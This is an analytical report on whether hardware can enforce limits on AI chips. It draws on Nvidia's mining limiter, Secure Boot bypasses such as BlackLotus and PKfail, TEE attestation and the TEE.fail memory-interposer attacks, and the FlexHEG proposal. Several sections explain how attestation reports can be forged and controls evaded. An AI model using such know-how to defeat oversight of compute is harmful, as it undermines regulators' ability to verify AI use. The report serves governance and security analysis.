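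In late February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ said it had stolen more than a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including the source code for drivers and firmware. The group demanded an update that removed the limiter from the whole RTX 30 series, according to messages quoted by Sophos, and threatened to publish hardware files if Nvidia refused. It also offered to sell a full bypass of the limiter's second version, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*. On 1 March it instead demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022).

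Nvidia kept the limiter for another seven months. The thieves do not seem to have published their bypass, and nobody has shown that NiceHash used the stolen code. The episode is still a warning for AI chips, because Nvidia could have removed the limiter, as the group wanted, from every card whose owner installed a single update.

### Graphics cards and AI chips

Cryptocurrency miners were unlike the expected buyers of AI chips. Nvidia sold GeForce cards through shops to thousands of people it could not identify, and a miner who installed a bypass risked very little. Most proposals for limits on AI chips exclude consumer cards and cover only data-centre chips, which a much smaller number of large companies buy. CNAS also wants a record of who owns each chip, backed by inspections where necessary. A cloud company that ran a bypass on thousands of chips would have to keep its staff quiet and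 would risk losing its supply of new chips. Those risks would not deter someone using smuggled chips, so the mining limiter is a better guide to that case.

There was also less to gain from breaking the mining limiter than there would be from breaking controls on an AI chip, yet the limiter still failed. An RTX 3060 without its limit earned about $5 a day, whereas access to advanced AI chips is a matter of national strategy. Rohlf expects opponents of a chip-based export control to invest far more in breaking it than anyone has invested in jailbreaking an iPhone.

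But Nvidia could have tried harder. It never limited the RTX 3090, and it was willing to sell miners other cards. A company that faced legal penalties for a broken limit would probably check its drivers more carefully before release, and might put the limit in the chip itself. So the limiter's failure is stronger evidence against a low-effort limit in a driver than against the hardened security modules that CNAS proposes. A better-protected module would still have to detect the forbidden work, unless it limited all work equally.

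## Secure Boot on personal computers

Secure Boot is a rule in a personal computer's firmware that lets the machine start only approved software. Microsoft introduced it with Windows 8, and almost every PC shipped since 2011 has it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft just issued a Secure Boot warning for 2026* (2026). Nvidia could end its mining limit with a single driver because it wrote the driver and designed the cards, but control of Secure Boot is divided among Microsoft, the PC makers and their firmware suppliers. They all have to cooperate to change it, and that has taken years even when criminals were already selling a way around it.

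Secure Boot mostly protects the computer's owner. It is meant to block bootkits, malicious programs that load before the operating system and can switch off its defences. An owner who doesn't want it can turn it off in the firmware's settings menu. Its history therefore provides little evidence about whether a constraint can hold against the person who has the machine, but it does show how hard it is to repair a constraint once it is in a very large number of machines.

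### Who controls which keys

As a PC starts, its firmware checks a series of signatures, ending with that of the boot loader, the program that starts Windows or another operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes the keys and lists used for these checks. A certificate here is a public key with its holder's name and an expiry date.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
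|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | Authorises changes to the key enrolment keys | Usually the PC's manufacturer |
| Key enrolment keys (KEK) | Authorise changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | Microsoft and, on some PCs, the manufacturer |
| Allowed list (DB) | Holds the certificates of approved signers | Microsoft and the manufacturer |
| Forbidden list (DBX) | Identifies software and signers that the firmware must refuse, even if a signature is valid | Microsoft, which issues the updates |

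Microsoft can use its enrolment key to approve or revoke software on PCs from many manufacturers. But it can't replace that key on its own, because the change must be signed with the platform key. Microsoft also depends on each manufacturer's firmware to store every change correctly.

### LoJax: an intruder in the firmware

In September 2018 the security company ESET reported the first known case of attackers hiding malicious code in a victim's UEFI firmware. UEFI is the modern standard for PC firmware, and Secure Boot is part of it. ESET named the malware LoJax and attributed it to Sednit, the hacking group that the US Department of Justice blamed for breaking into the Democratic National Committee. Sednit had used parts of LoJax against a few government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, and ESET's *LoJax* (2018) confirms that the group got its code into the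 firmware in at least one case.

The code was stored in the memory chip that holds the firmware, and it put malware back on the disk whenever the PC started. Reinstalling Windows or replacing the hard disk did not remove it. The victim had to rewrite the chip with clean firmware made for that motherboard, or replace the motherboard, according to ESET (2018).

Secure Boot would not have stopped LoJax, because it checks software that comes from outside the firmware's memory, and LoJax was stored in that memory. ESET got this wrong at first and corrected its advice two weeks later. The attack only worked on PCs whose firmware memory protections were faulty or badly configured. Intel's Boot Guard, available since 2013, uses the processor to check the firmware and would have prevented an infected PC from starting.

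ESET found signs that Sednit had tried to copy the idea from LoJack, anti-theft software that reports where a stolen laptop is. Laptop makers build part of LoJack into the firmware so that a thief can't remove it by wiping the disk. Sednit also used altered copies of LoJack's own program.

If owners can't change the part of a computer that holds a constraint, they also can't remove an intruder's code from it. This matters for AI chips because their security modules would be an attractive target for a state that had got into the supply chain. Wiping the server would leave the intruder's code in place, and the customer might have no way to look for it. The more thoroughly a designer locks the owner out of the module, the more the owner has to rely on the manufacturer to find and remove such code.

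### BlackLotus: old software with a valid signature

In January 2022 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows boot loader that let attackers bypass Secure Boot. The fix replaced the boot loader, but the old versions still carried valid Microsoft signatures, and Microsoft had not put them on the forbidden list. An attacker could therefore install an old boot loader on a fully updated PC, and the firmware would accept it.

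By October 2022, somebody was selling a bootkit called BlackLotus on hacking forums for $5,000. It was the first publicly known bootkit to defeat Secure Boot. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) confirmed that it worked on fully updated Windows 11 PCs and could disable the disk encryption and antivirus software that come with Windows. The developer probably didn't discover much, since ESET thinks they adapted demonstration code that had been public since August 2022.

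BlackLotus still needed administrator rights or physical access to the PC. ESET found only six installers and concluded that few criminals had begun using it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) disagreed both with people who called the malware unstoppable and with those who thought Microsoft's patches had ended the threat. Its *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) warned that the patches could give some organisations a false sense of security.

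Once installed, BlackLotus made the PC accept the attacker's key. Secure Boot stayed on and kept checking signatures, but it approved the malware at every start. An administrator who checked only whether Secure Boot was on would have missed the infection. Many PCs have a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, that records which software has started. The NSA says that this record would show the infection after the next restart, although the chip could not prevent it. A regulator who relies on attestation from AI chips would likewise need to know whether a chip's checks were on and which software and keys it had accepted.

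### Why Microsoft could not simply revoke the old software

The vulnerable boot loaders could not all be blocked because Secure Boot's forbidden list was too small to hold them, as the NSA confirmed. BlackLotus's seller advertised that the flaw affected hundreds of boot loaders still in use. The NSA advised most organisations against adding entries to the list by hand, since the malware's developers could quickly switch to a boot loader that was not on it.

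Microsoft first tried to save space on the forbidden list by releasing a policy in May 2023 that blocked old boot loaders by version number. It used the list only for boot loaders that the policy didn't cover. *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* (Ogbuanya, 2024) explains that Microsoft later found several ways round this protection. In April 2024 Microsoft therefore proposed to revoke the 2011 certificate behind every Windows boot loader it had signed until then, which would replace hundreds of entries on the list with one.

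From July 2024 Microsoft also offered to store a minimum version number in the firmware. Newer boot loaders do not run if their own number is lower. Microsoft can therefore retire a faulty boot loader in future without filling the list. The method is much like the numbered licences that O'Gara and colleagues suggest for AI chips.

Revoking the whole certificate also blocks good software. A PC that has made the change will no longer start from an installation disc, recovery drive or network server that uses an old boot loader. Network servers are especially awkward because an organisation can't move a server to the new boot loader until every PC that starts from it accepts the new certificate, and it can't revoke the old certificate on those PCs until the server has moved. If a PC revoked the old certificate before it had the new one, it would not start Windows at all, so Microsoft linked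 the steps to prevent its own update tools from applying them in the wrong order.

Some firmware could not make the change even when the steps were done in the right order. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) lists HP computers that needed new firmware first, and devices with Qualcomm chips on which Microsoft blocked the change because of firmware faults. Certain VMware virtual machines, which are simulated PCs, would fail to start after the change. Microsoft could not test every combination of hardware and firmware, so it told organisations to test at least one device of each type they owned.

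A mistaken revocation would also be hard to undo. While Secure Boot is on, nobody can reverse the revocation, even by reformatting the disk. Microsoft had good reason to design it this way, since malware with control of Windows could otherwise do the same. If a PC won't start, its owner can still open the firmware menu, turn Secure Boot off and restore the factory keys. That is acceptable because Secure Boot is meant to protect the owner. A chip that enforces a limit against its owner could not let the owner override it in this way, so its manufacturer would have to be even more careful before revoking anything.

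These difficulties show in Microsoft's timetable. It released its first protection against the old boot loaders on 9 May 2023, but customers had to turn it on manually. Microsoft's *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023) scheduled simpler steps for 11 July and automatic enforcement on all Windows devices for the first quarter of 2024. Enforcement did not begin that quarter, and in April 2024 Microsoft replaced the protections with the plan to revoke the certificate. In June it said it was reconsidering the enforcement date, and in July it began encouraging customers to apply the change themselves. It later ruled out enforcement before January 2026 and promised at least six months' warning. When Microsoft revised its guidance in June 2026, nearly four and a half years after fixing the original flaw, it still had not set a date.

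### PKfail: test keys in finished products

BlackLotus bypassed the forbidden list, but anyone who holds a PC's platform key can rewrite both the allowed and forbidden lists. In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly reported that hundreds of PC and server models used platform keys that nobody should have trusted. Most came from American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes firmware that computer makers adapt. AMI had included test keys in its sample code, apparently expecting the makers to replace them. Many makers shipped the test keys anyway, although the keys' certificates contained warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST".

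Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) scanned tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found such keys in more than 10% of them. It listed almost 850 affected devices, with firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024. Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw now affects 972 devices and 791 firmware* later reported 972 affected models.

A single leak of a shared test key exposes every product that uses it. Binarly found the private half of one such key in source code that someone, allegedly an employee of a firmware contractor, had posted on GitHub. Only a four-character password protected the key, and the code stayed online for at least four months. Seven companies, including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, used the key in 364 products, from gaming laptops to server motherboards. An attacker with the key and administrator access to any of these machines could approve their own boot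 software without finding a flaw in the machine's code.

The industry had known about the problem since 2016, when a public database of security flaws listed it. The number of new firmware images with test keys fell between 2017 and 2020 and then rose again, and Binarly suggests that companies may have forgotten about the problem. After the 2024 report, people uploaded 10,095 firmware images to Binarly's free checking service, and 791 of them had untrusted keys. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that these uploads, which were not a random sample, added medical devices, cash machines and voting machines to the list of affected products. Devices still on sale contained a 2011 test key made by Insyde, another firmware company.

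Owners can repair an affected machine by installing new firmware from its maker. Microsoft and its partners also released a tool that replaces the platform key, according to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws. The repair is possible because the platform key sits in memory that the maker can rewrite, but somebody has to apply it to each machine.

Moving the check into hardware does not prevent this kind of mistake. In 2023 Binarly found that several manufacturers were shipping products that relied on leaked private keys for Boot Guard, the Intel feature that would have stopped LoJax. Intel had distributed those keys in its sample code. The security of an AI chip would likewise depend on who generates the signing keys, who receives copies and whether each product line has its own.

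### When the 2011 certificates expired

All Windows PCs with Secure Boot had carried the same set of Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011. In 2026, these became the first Secure Boot certificates to expire. Microsoft's enrolment key certificate expired on 24 June, the certificate for other companies' boot software on 27 June, and the certificate for Windows' own boot loader on 19 October.

Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls replacing the Secure Boot certificates one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the history of Windows PCs and their suppliers. It refers to "millions of unique device configurations", but Microsoft did not say how many PCs needed new certificates. Almost all PCs shipped in 2025 already had them, as did many built in 2024. Most others were to receive them through ordinary monthly Windows updates, though some needed new firmware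 from their manufacturer first.

Microsoft sent the certificates out gradually, and only to PCs that showed enough signs that the update would succeed. It widened the group in early June, shortly before the first certificate expired, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026). On 29 June, two days after the second certificate expired, Microsoft published advice for people whose PCs could not install the update, according to its *Updates and announcements* (2026). It had paused delivery to some PCs because of known faults. These PCs included a number of HP models, according to APH Networks' *Secure Boot certificate updates are broken on some PCs, Microsoft confirms*.

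Microsoft also warned that in a few cases a PC might not start after receiving the certificates, or might ask for the recovery key to its encrypted disk. For some virtual machines, administrators had to install a fix on both the simulated PC and the server running it, according to Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates*.

Other PCs may never get the new certificates. Microsoft left out those running Windows 10 or older unless their owners had enrolled in its extended support programme. *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reported in July that some older machines also need firmware that their manufacturers no longer supply.

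Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the new certificates still starts normally and installs ordinary Windows updates after the old ones expire. But it can't receive new protections for the boot process, including additions to the forbidden list, so it will remain exposed to future attacks like BlackLotus. Newer operating systems or hardware may also eventually fail to start on it.

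The old certificate's expiry also did not complete the fix for BlackLotus. A PC continues to accept boot loaders signed with that certificate until somebody adds the certificate to the forbidden list.

### Planning for new keys

Secure Boot's designers provided a way to change its keys and revoke software. But they gave the forbidden list too little space, and the certificates went unreplaced for so long that firmware faults could go unnoticed in machines people had used for years. An embedded constraint needs a working way to change its keys from the start, and its makers should practise changing them while few devices are in use. They also have to arrange for someone to sign and deliver updates for as long as the devices last, even if a manufacturer closes or stops supporting an old model.

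AI chips would avoid some of these difficulties. A few companies design nearly all AI chips, and a company that makes both the chip and its firmware could test an update on every chip model it has sold. It could also reserve far more memory for revocations.

Microsoft also had an easier job because most PC owners wanted the update or at least did not resist it. A smuggler would refuse any update that tightened a limit. If a chip kept working with expired keys, as PCs do, the smuggler could ignore the update indefinitely. The CNAS proposal would block a chip with expired keys, but then a failed update like those on the HP models would also stop an honest customer's chip. Microsoft could pause its updates and let the expiry date pass because PCs kept running, so the events of 2026 don't show how well a stricter design would have worked.

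Windows Update also uses certificates, to confirm that a PC is connected to Microsoft's real servers. Some of these will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*. Most devices will get the replacements through monthly updates, but for some versions of Windows, administrators will have to act before those dates.

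## Trusted execution environments in data centres

Many server processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to shield code and data even from the machine's operator. A TEE can also give a remote party a signed statement of what it is running. This is better evidence than Secure Boot provides. Secure Boot controls which software a PC starts, but a remote party can't rely on it because malware such as BlackLotus can get itself approved while leaving it switched on. Cloud companies sell TEE protection as "confidential computing", and Nvidia has offered it on data-centre AI chips since the H100.

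A trusted execution environment could in principle let a developer or regulator check what an AI chip was doing in somebody else's data centre. But in October 2025, researchers showed that a person with access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge the evidence used for this check.

### How a TEE keeps the operator out

Encryption can protect stored files and network messages, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Anyone who controls the server's operating system can then read the data from memory. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

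Newer server TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share a physical server with others. Intel's older SGX protects selected parts of a program. When the operator starts a protected virtual machine, the processor creates an encryption key for it that the operator's software cannot read. Data stays readable inside the processor, but circuits at the chip's edge encrypt it on its way to the memory modules and decrypt it when it returns. If the operator's software tries to read the protected memory, an Intel server returns a fixed pattern instead of the data, according to Intel (2026).

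The operator can still switch off the virtual machine, because TEEs do not guarantee that a program will keep running. A TEE therefore cannot force an operator to run a safety filter. It can only let someone else check whether the filter is running and, if it is not, withhold something the operator needs, such as a decryption key.

### From a fused secret to a signed report

The operator starts the protected virtual machine and could start a different one instead, so the customer needs evidence of what software it contains. Attestation provides this evidence. The customer sends a fresh random number, which stops the operator from replaying an old report. The processor calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the hash and the random number with a key that only the processor should have. The customer checks the signature, traces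 the certificates back to the manufacturer, and compares the hash with the expected value.

All of this depends on the signing key, because anyone with a copy could sign a report about software that was not running.

Nvidia has published few details of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together from patents, Nvidia's open-source code and experiments on an H100:

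1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the GPU. Each GPU has its own key, which nobody can change, and Nvidia issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, its boot ROM runs, and the GPU loads the first piece of replaceable firmware after checking Nvidia's signature on it.
3. The GPU combines the fused secret with measurements of the firmware to create a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would therefore produce a different attestation key.
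4. The GPU uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, which links the second key to the one from the factory.
5. On request, the GPU produces a report containing 64 measurement records, with hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs it with the attestation key.
6. The verifier, a program that checks the report, follows the certificates back to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia. If any hash is wrong, the GPU fails the check.

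The verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, so a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. Verification still depends on trusting Nvidia, which made the chip, issued the certificates and chose the reference values.

Outsiders can check only part of this system. Some of the software was closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could not tell whether it was safe, and Nvidia has not documented what most of the H100's control settings do. When the researchers switched an H100 into confidential mode, it hid nearly all of these settings from the server's operator, but 1,042 fields still returned values. Some information sent with commands to the GPU was also unencrypted. The leaks they confirmed and reported to Nvidia exposed details about commands rather than a model's weights or a user's data.

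### Why the GPU needs a trustworthy CPU

A GPU relies on a CPU, the server's main processor, to send it work. Nvidia's confidential mode runs only with a CPU that has its own TEE. A protected virtual machine on that CPU holds the code and data before they reach the GPU. It also configures the GPU, checks its attestation report and agrees with it on the keys that encrypt traffic between the two chips. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises this virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too.

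A remote party therefore needs a report from each chip. Intel's verification service collects evidence from the CPU and GPU separately and passes the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. But a valid GPU report shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in the right state. The software on the CPU has to ensure that this GPU is the one doing the work, and only the CPU's report can show the remote party that this software has not been tampered with. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can bypass the GPU's protection without compromising the GPU.

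### What attestation could do for AI

A trusted execution environment (TEE) could let a developer send a model to a customer's data centre without letting the customer read its weights. The developer would encrypt the weights and release the key only to a server whose attestation report showed the right hardware and software. The customer could run the model but could not copy it or fine-tune away its refusals. This would be a compromise between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

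Attestation could also show a customer or regulator that a server was running a particular model with its filters in place. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of this, which produces evidence of how a language model was trained, tested or used. It runs on an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100.

A company that wants to prove it fine-tuned a model on an approved dataset can run the training in a protected virtual machine. Software in the machine hashes the original model, the dataset and the settings, runs the training, then hashes the finished model and adds the GPU's attestation report. The Intel processor signs all of this as one report, which links the finished model to the dataset. A regulator can compare the hashes with reference values from an authority it trusts, and the company does not have to reveal the data or the weights.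 The system can also link the answers in a chat session to a particular model.

Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, so they have to stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter them during training. The system therefore hashes each record as the training software reads it. Because the software usually reads records in random order, the system combines the hashes with a method that gives the same result in any order. The system slowed common operations by less than 11%.

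Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a program called Tamarin Prover to verify that an attacker could not cheat the protocol. The proof assumes the hardware works as intended. They explicitly exclude physical attacks, including devices attached to the memory connections and swapped GPUs. They published in January 2026, three months after other researchers had used a device on the memory connections to take signing keys from Intel servers with TDX.

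Even with perfect hardware, an attestation report would show which filter is running but not how well it works. Nvidia's drivers, for example, were genuine and signed, but miners could get round the mining limit they enforced. The report would also cover only the server that produced it, so an operator could let the regulator check a server running the approved model while running a modified model on another. The regulator would need some other way to find out how many chips the operator had.

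### The cost in speed

Speed is no longer a strong objection to TEEs for running AI models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without TEE protection on a server with eight B200 chips. With protection on, well-configured systems ran trained models about 1% to 3% slower. Unadapted standard software ran 30% to 40% slower, and training ran 10% to 13% slower.

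Almost all of the slowdown from a trusted execution environment comes from communication. The GPU does its arithmetic at full speed, but the server must encrypt traffic between chips, and each command to a GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer. Software that sends many small commands therefore slows down most, but engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands. They can reduce the slowdown less in training, because the GPUs must constantly exchange results.

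If a $1 billion training run slowed by the same proportion, the protection would add more than $100 million to its cost. However, Asad and Grunseid tested only one server and did not measure encrypted traffic between servers, which large training runs depend on. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting a small slowdown. They also assumed the protection was secure and measured only the slowdown.

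### Three attacks on server memory

Within a month in autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access defeat these protections cheaply. All three used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the device used in the Battering RAM attack for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried out the WireTap attack with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues then extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer memory used with the latest server processors.

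| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key from an Intel server using SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel servers, and signing keys from inside a protected AMD virtual machine |

The Intel servers in the TEE.fail research were rated fully trusted and up to date when the researchers extracted their keys. With such a key, the researchers could sign a false report for a virtual machine that had no protection. They could also present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. By doing both, they passed Nvidia's check while running work on a GPU outside any TEE. One of the applications they attacked this way was a front end for a language model.

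An attacker needs physical access to the server's motherboard and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system. That would be difficult for an outsider to get, but the server's owner already has both. A news report that Schneier quotes describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, and some organisations that relied on TEEs had argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory. Chuang and colleagues showed that a hobbyist could carry out such an attack with basic tools and outdated instruments. An estimate of the cost of tampering with an AI chip could be just as wrong if nobody has seriously tried to do it cheaply.

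The underlying weakness is that the processors use deterministic encryption, so the same data stored at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Someone who watches the memory for long enough can recognise repeated values without the encryption key. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier SGX chips for PCs used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that strength so that its server chips could protect up to a terabyte.

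### How far one stolen key goes

An attacker who steals a key from one machine can use it to sign false reports about others, without repeating the physical work on each server, until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM can leave no trace, so inspectors who examined a server afterwards might find nothing wrong. That is a problem for a treaty of the kind Ansari proposes, where tampering by a state is supposed to leave evidence.

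Encrypted model weights would be even more exposed, because revoking a key does not recover a secret that has already leaked. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret, a blockchain network whose participants all kept the same master key inside their TEEs. They attacked one machine and obtained the key that protected the whole network. If a developer sent the same encrypted model to 100 customers, breaking one customer's TEE could release the weights to everyone.

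None of the three attacks extracted a secret from inside a GPU. The attacked CPUs used separate memory modules, whereas an H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, with dense connections and protective layers. Gu and colleagues say that probing inside such a package would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. A constraint that the GPU checked entirely inside its own package would not have the weakness that TEE.fail exploited. It might have other weaknesses, but attaching cheap equipment to the server's memory would not be enough to exploit them.

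### The makers' reply

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the TEE.fail attack as a fault to repair. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such physical attacks were outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix.

Intel's technical documentation lists full protection against software attacks. Against physical attacks, it lists only partial secrecy and no protection against someone putting old data back into memory. A stronger mode, available on some chips, adds partial protection against altered data but still cannot stop old data from being replayed. The encryption works best if the attacker sees the encrypted memory only once, for example after stealing a server that has been switched off.

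Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to protect against. He has a point about how companies present the technology, since a promise to keep data from the cloud provider means little if the provider can attach a device to the memory. Intel and AMD have a reasonable defence, because a large cloud company that attacked its own customers would risk its business, and TEEs still protect those customers from hackers and dishonest remote administrators.

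Manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres where customers trust the operator to guard the building. That protection does not help enforce AI constraints against the owner, who controls access to the hardware. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home, as long as its attestation report was valid. A regulator that trusted reports from an AI company's private data centre would, like those networks, be assuming that a valid report is reliable even when the owner has physical access to the server.

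### Repairs and new hardware in 2026

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change the memory encryption in its current processors through an update, so the weakness will remain in those chips, much like the boot ROM flaws in the Nintendo Switch and older iPhones. Programmers can make some data harder to recognise by mixing in random values, but Intel says the values have to change on every write to give better protection, which uses extra memory. The chip would still have the flaw, so every program would have to protect its own secrets this way.

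Some blockchain projects have responded by accepting a report only if the machine appears to be in a recognised cloud data centre, or if its processor is on a list of those known to be in a secure place. This is sensible, but it means trusting the people who guard the building, and many of these projects adopted TEEs to avoid such trust.

Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects more of the hardware. Announced in January 2026, it is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that encrypts every connection between them, according to VentureBeat. It had entered production by June, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Nvidia supplies both the CPUs and the GPUs, so it could link their reports more closely than two separate companies can. But the memory on the Intel and AMD servers was encrypted too, so a buyer who wanted protection from the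 rack's owner would need to know whether Nvidia's encryption hides repeated values and whether anyone outside the company had attacked it with physical access to the hardware.

### AMD's flawed update check

An attacker could also defeat AMD's protection without opening the server, through a flaw (CVE-2024-56161) in AMD's system for updating microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD can issue new microcode to correct faults in chips it has already sold, and the processor is supposed to accept only updates that AMD has signed.

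Researchers at Google found that the signature check was unsound. According to AMD, someone with administrator rights could load malicious microcode and break the protection of an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The TEE is meant to protect customers from anyone with those rights, including the cloud operator. The check also depended on a secret key that many AMD processors shared, so an attacker who obtained it from one of them could use it against the others.

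*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) gives a timeline of the flaw's disclosure. Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers on 17 December. In January the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on its website before AMD had announced it. Google and AMD disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, but Google held back the details for another month to give server operators time to install the fix. In April, AMD added its newest processor generation, Zen 5, to the list of affected products.

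A permanent flaw is less serious if the designers have left a secure way to override it. AMD could not rewrite the faulty check, which was in read-only memory, but it made the chip use a corrected version with a secure method each time it started. AMD also updated a separate security processor on the chip so that the new check would be in place before the main processor could load a tampered update.

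Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires new start-up firmware from each computer's maker. Without it, a machine cannot load AMD's newer microcode and stays on the last compatible version, from October 2025. It will therefore miss later microcode updates, like the PCs that did not get new Secure Boot certificates.

Attestation makes this repair easier to enforce than Microsoft's. An AMD server's attestation report shows whether the server has the fix, so customers can refuse to send data to one that lacks it. Microsoft had no comparable way to make PC owners revoke old software. An AMD server without the fix still runs, though, so an operator who doesn't need anyone else's approval could ignore the fix.

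### Intruders, staff and owners

TEEs are most useful against a remote intruder. Someone who gains administrator rights on an ordinary server can read a model's weights from memory, but if the server has a TEE, they also need a flaw in the TEE. Researchers have found many such flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP, including AMD's faulty update check, though chipmakers can often fix them with updates. For a developer worried about hackers stealing its weights, the protection is well worth a 1% to 3% loss of speed.

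Staff at a cloud data centre are harder to stop. KU Leuven says maintenance workers or large-scale government surveillance could provide the necessary access, and The Hacker News (2025) adds that somebody could install the device before the server is delivered. Locks, cameras and careful purchasing make this more difficult, but a customer cannot confirm from an attestation report that the operator has taken these ordinary security measures.

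Current TEEs offer little protection against an operator who owns the server and wants to deceive a regulator. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs a small fraction of the price of one AI chip, and the attacker can reuse the stolen key. A smuggler would need to forge an attestation report only if someone withheld weights, licences or services until they received one.

Inspectors could make attestation more useful by checking that nobody had opened or modified the servers, but they would have to check regularly. Designers could also build the server or chip to resist tampering by its owner, which Intel and AMD did not set out to do. The FlexHEG proposal, for example, uses a sealed enclosure that detects tampering.

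## FlexHEG: a proposal for AI chips that enforce rules

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor the chip's work and could stop it. Unlike the makers of today's trusted execution environments, FlexHEG's designers assume that the chip's owner, possibly a state, may be the attacker.

The idea came from David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set out an early version in August 2024. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple followed it in April 2025 with a three-part report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. According to Ansari, a year later nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack.

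The designers intended FlexHEG mainly for agreements between rival states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that major states will not limit their own AI industries unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same. Ordinary inspections could expose secrets, and rival states are unlikely to find an outside body they all trust with such access. A FlexHEG chip could replace that body by confirming that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing how the company did it. The states could also have the chip enforce the limit.

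### The guarantee processor and the enclosure

The second processor, which the designers call the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in or out, along with some of the chip's internal state. It also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved recipients can read it. Because it is much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, its makers could publish the whole design for outsiders to check without giving away the AI chip's trade secrets.

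The AI chip's memory goes inside the enclosure too, so an attacker would have to open the enclosure to attach a device like the one used in TEE.fail. Sealing the memory in also avoids the need to encrypt its traffic. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that encrypting all traffic between an Nvidia H100 and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, while encrypting its fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3%.

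The enclosure has to detect anyone trying to break into it. Its walls could contain a mesh of conductors whose resistance changes if somebody cuts or drills through them. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature, and a battery would keep the sensors running when the power was off. If a sensor detected tampering, the device would erase its secret keys, including the one it uses to sign reports. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

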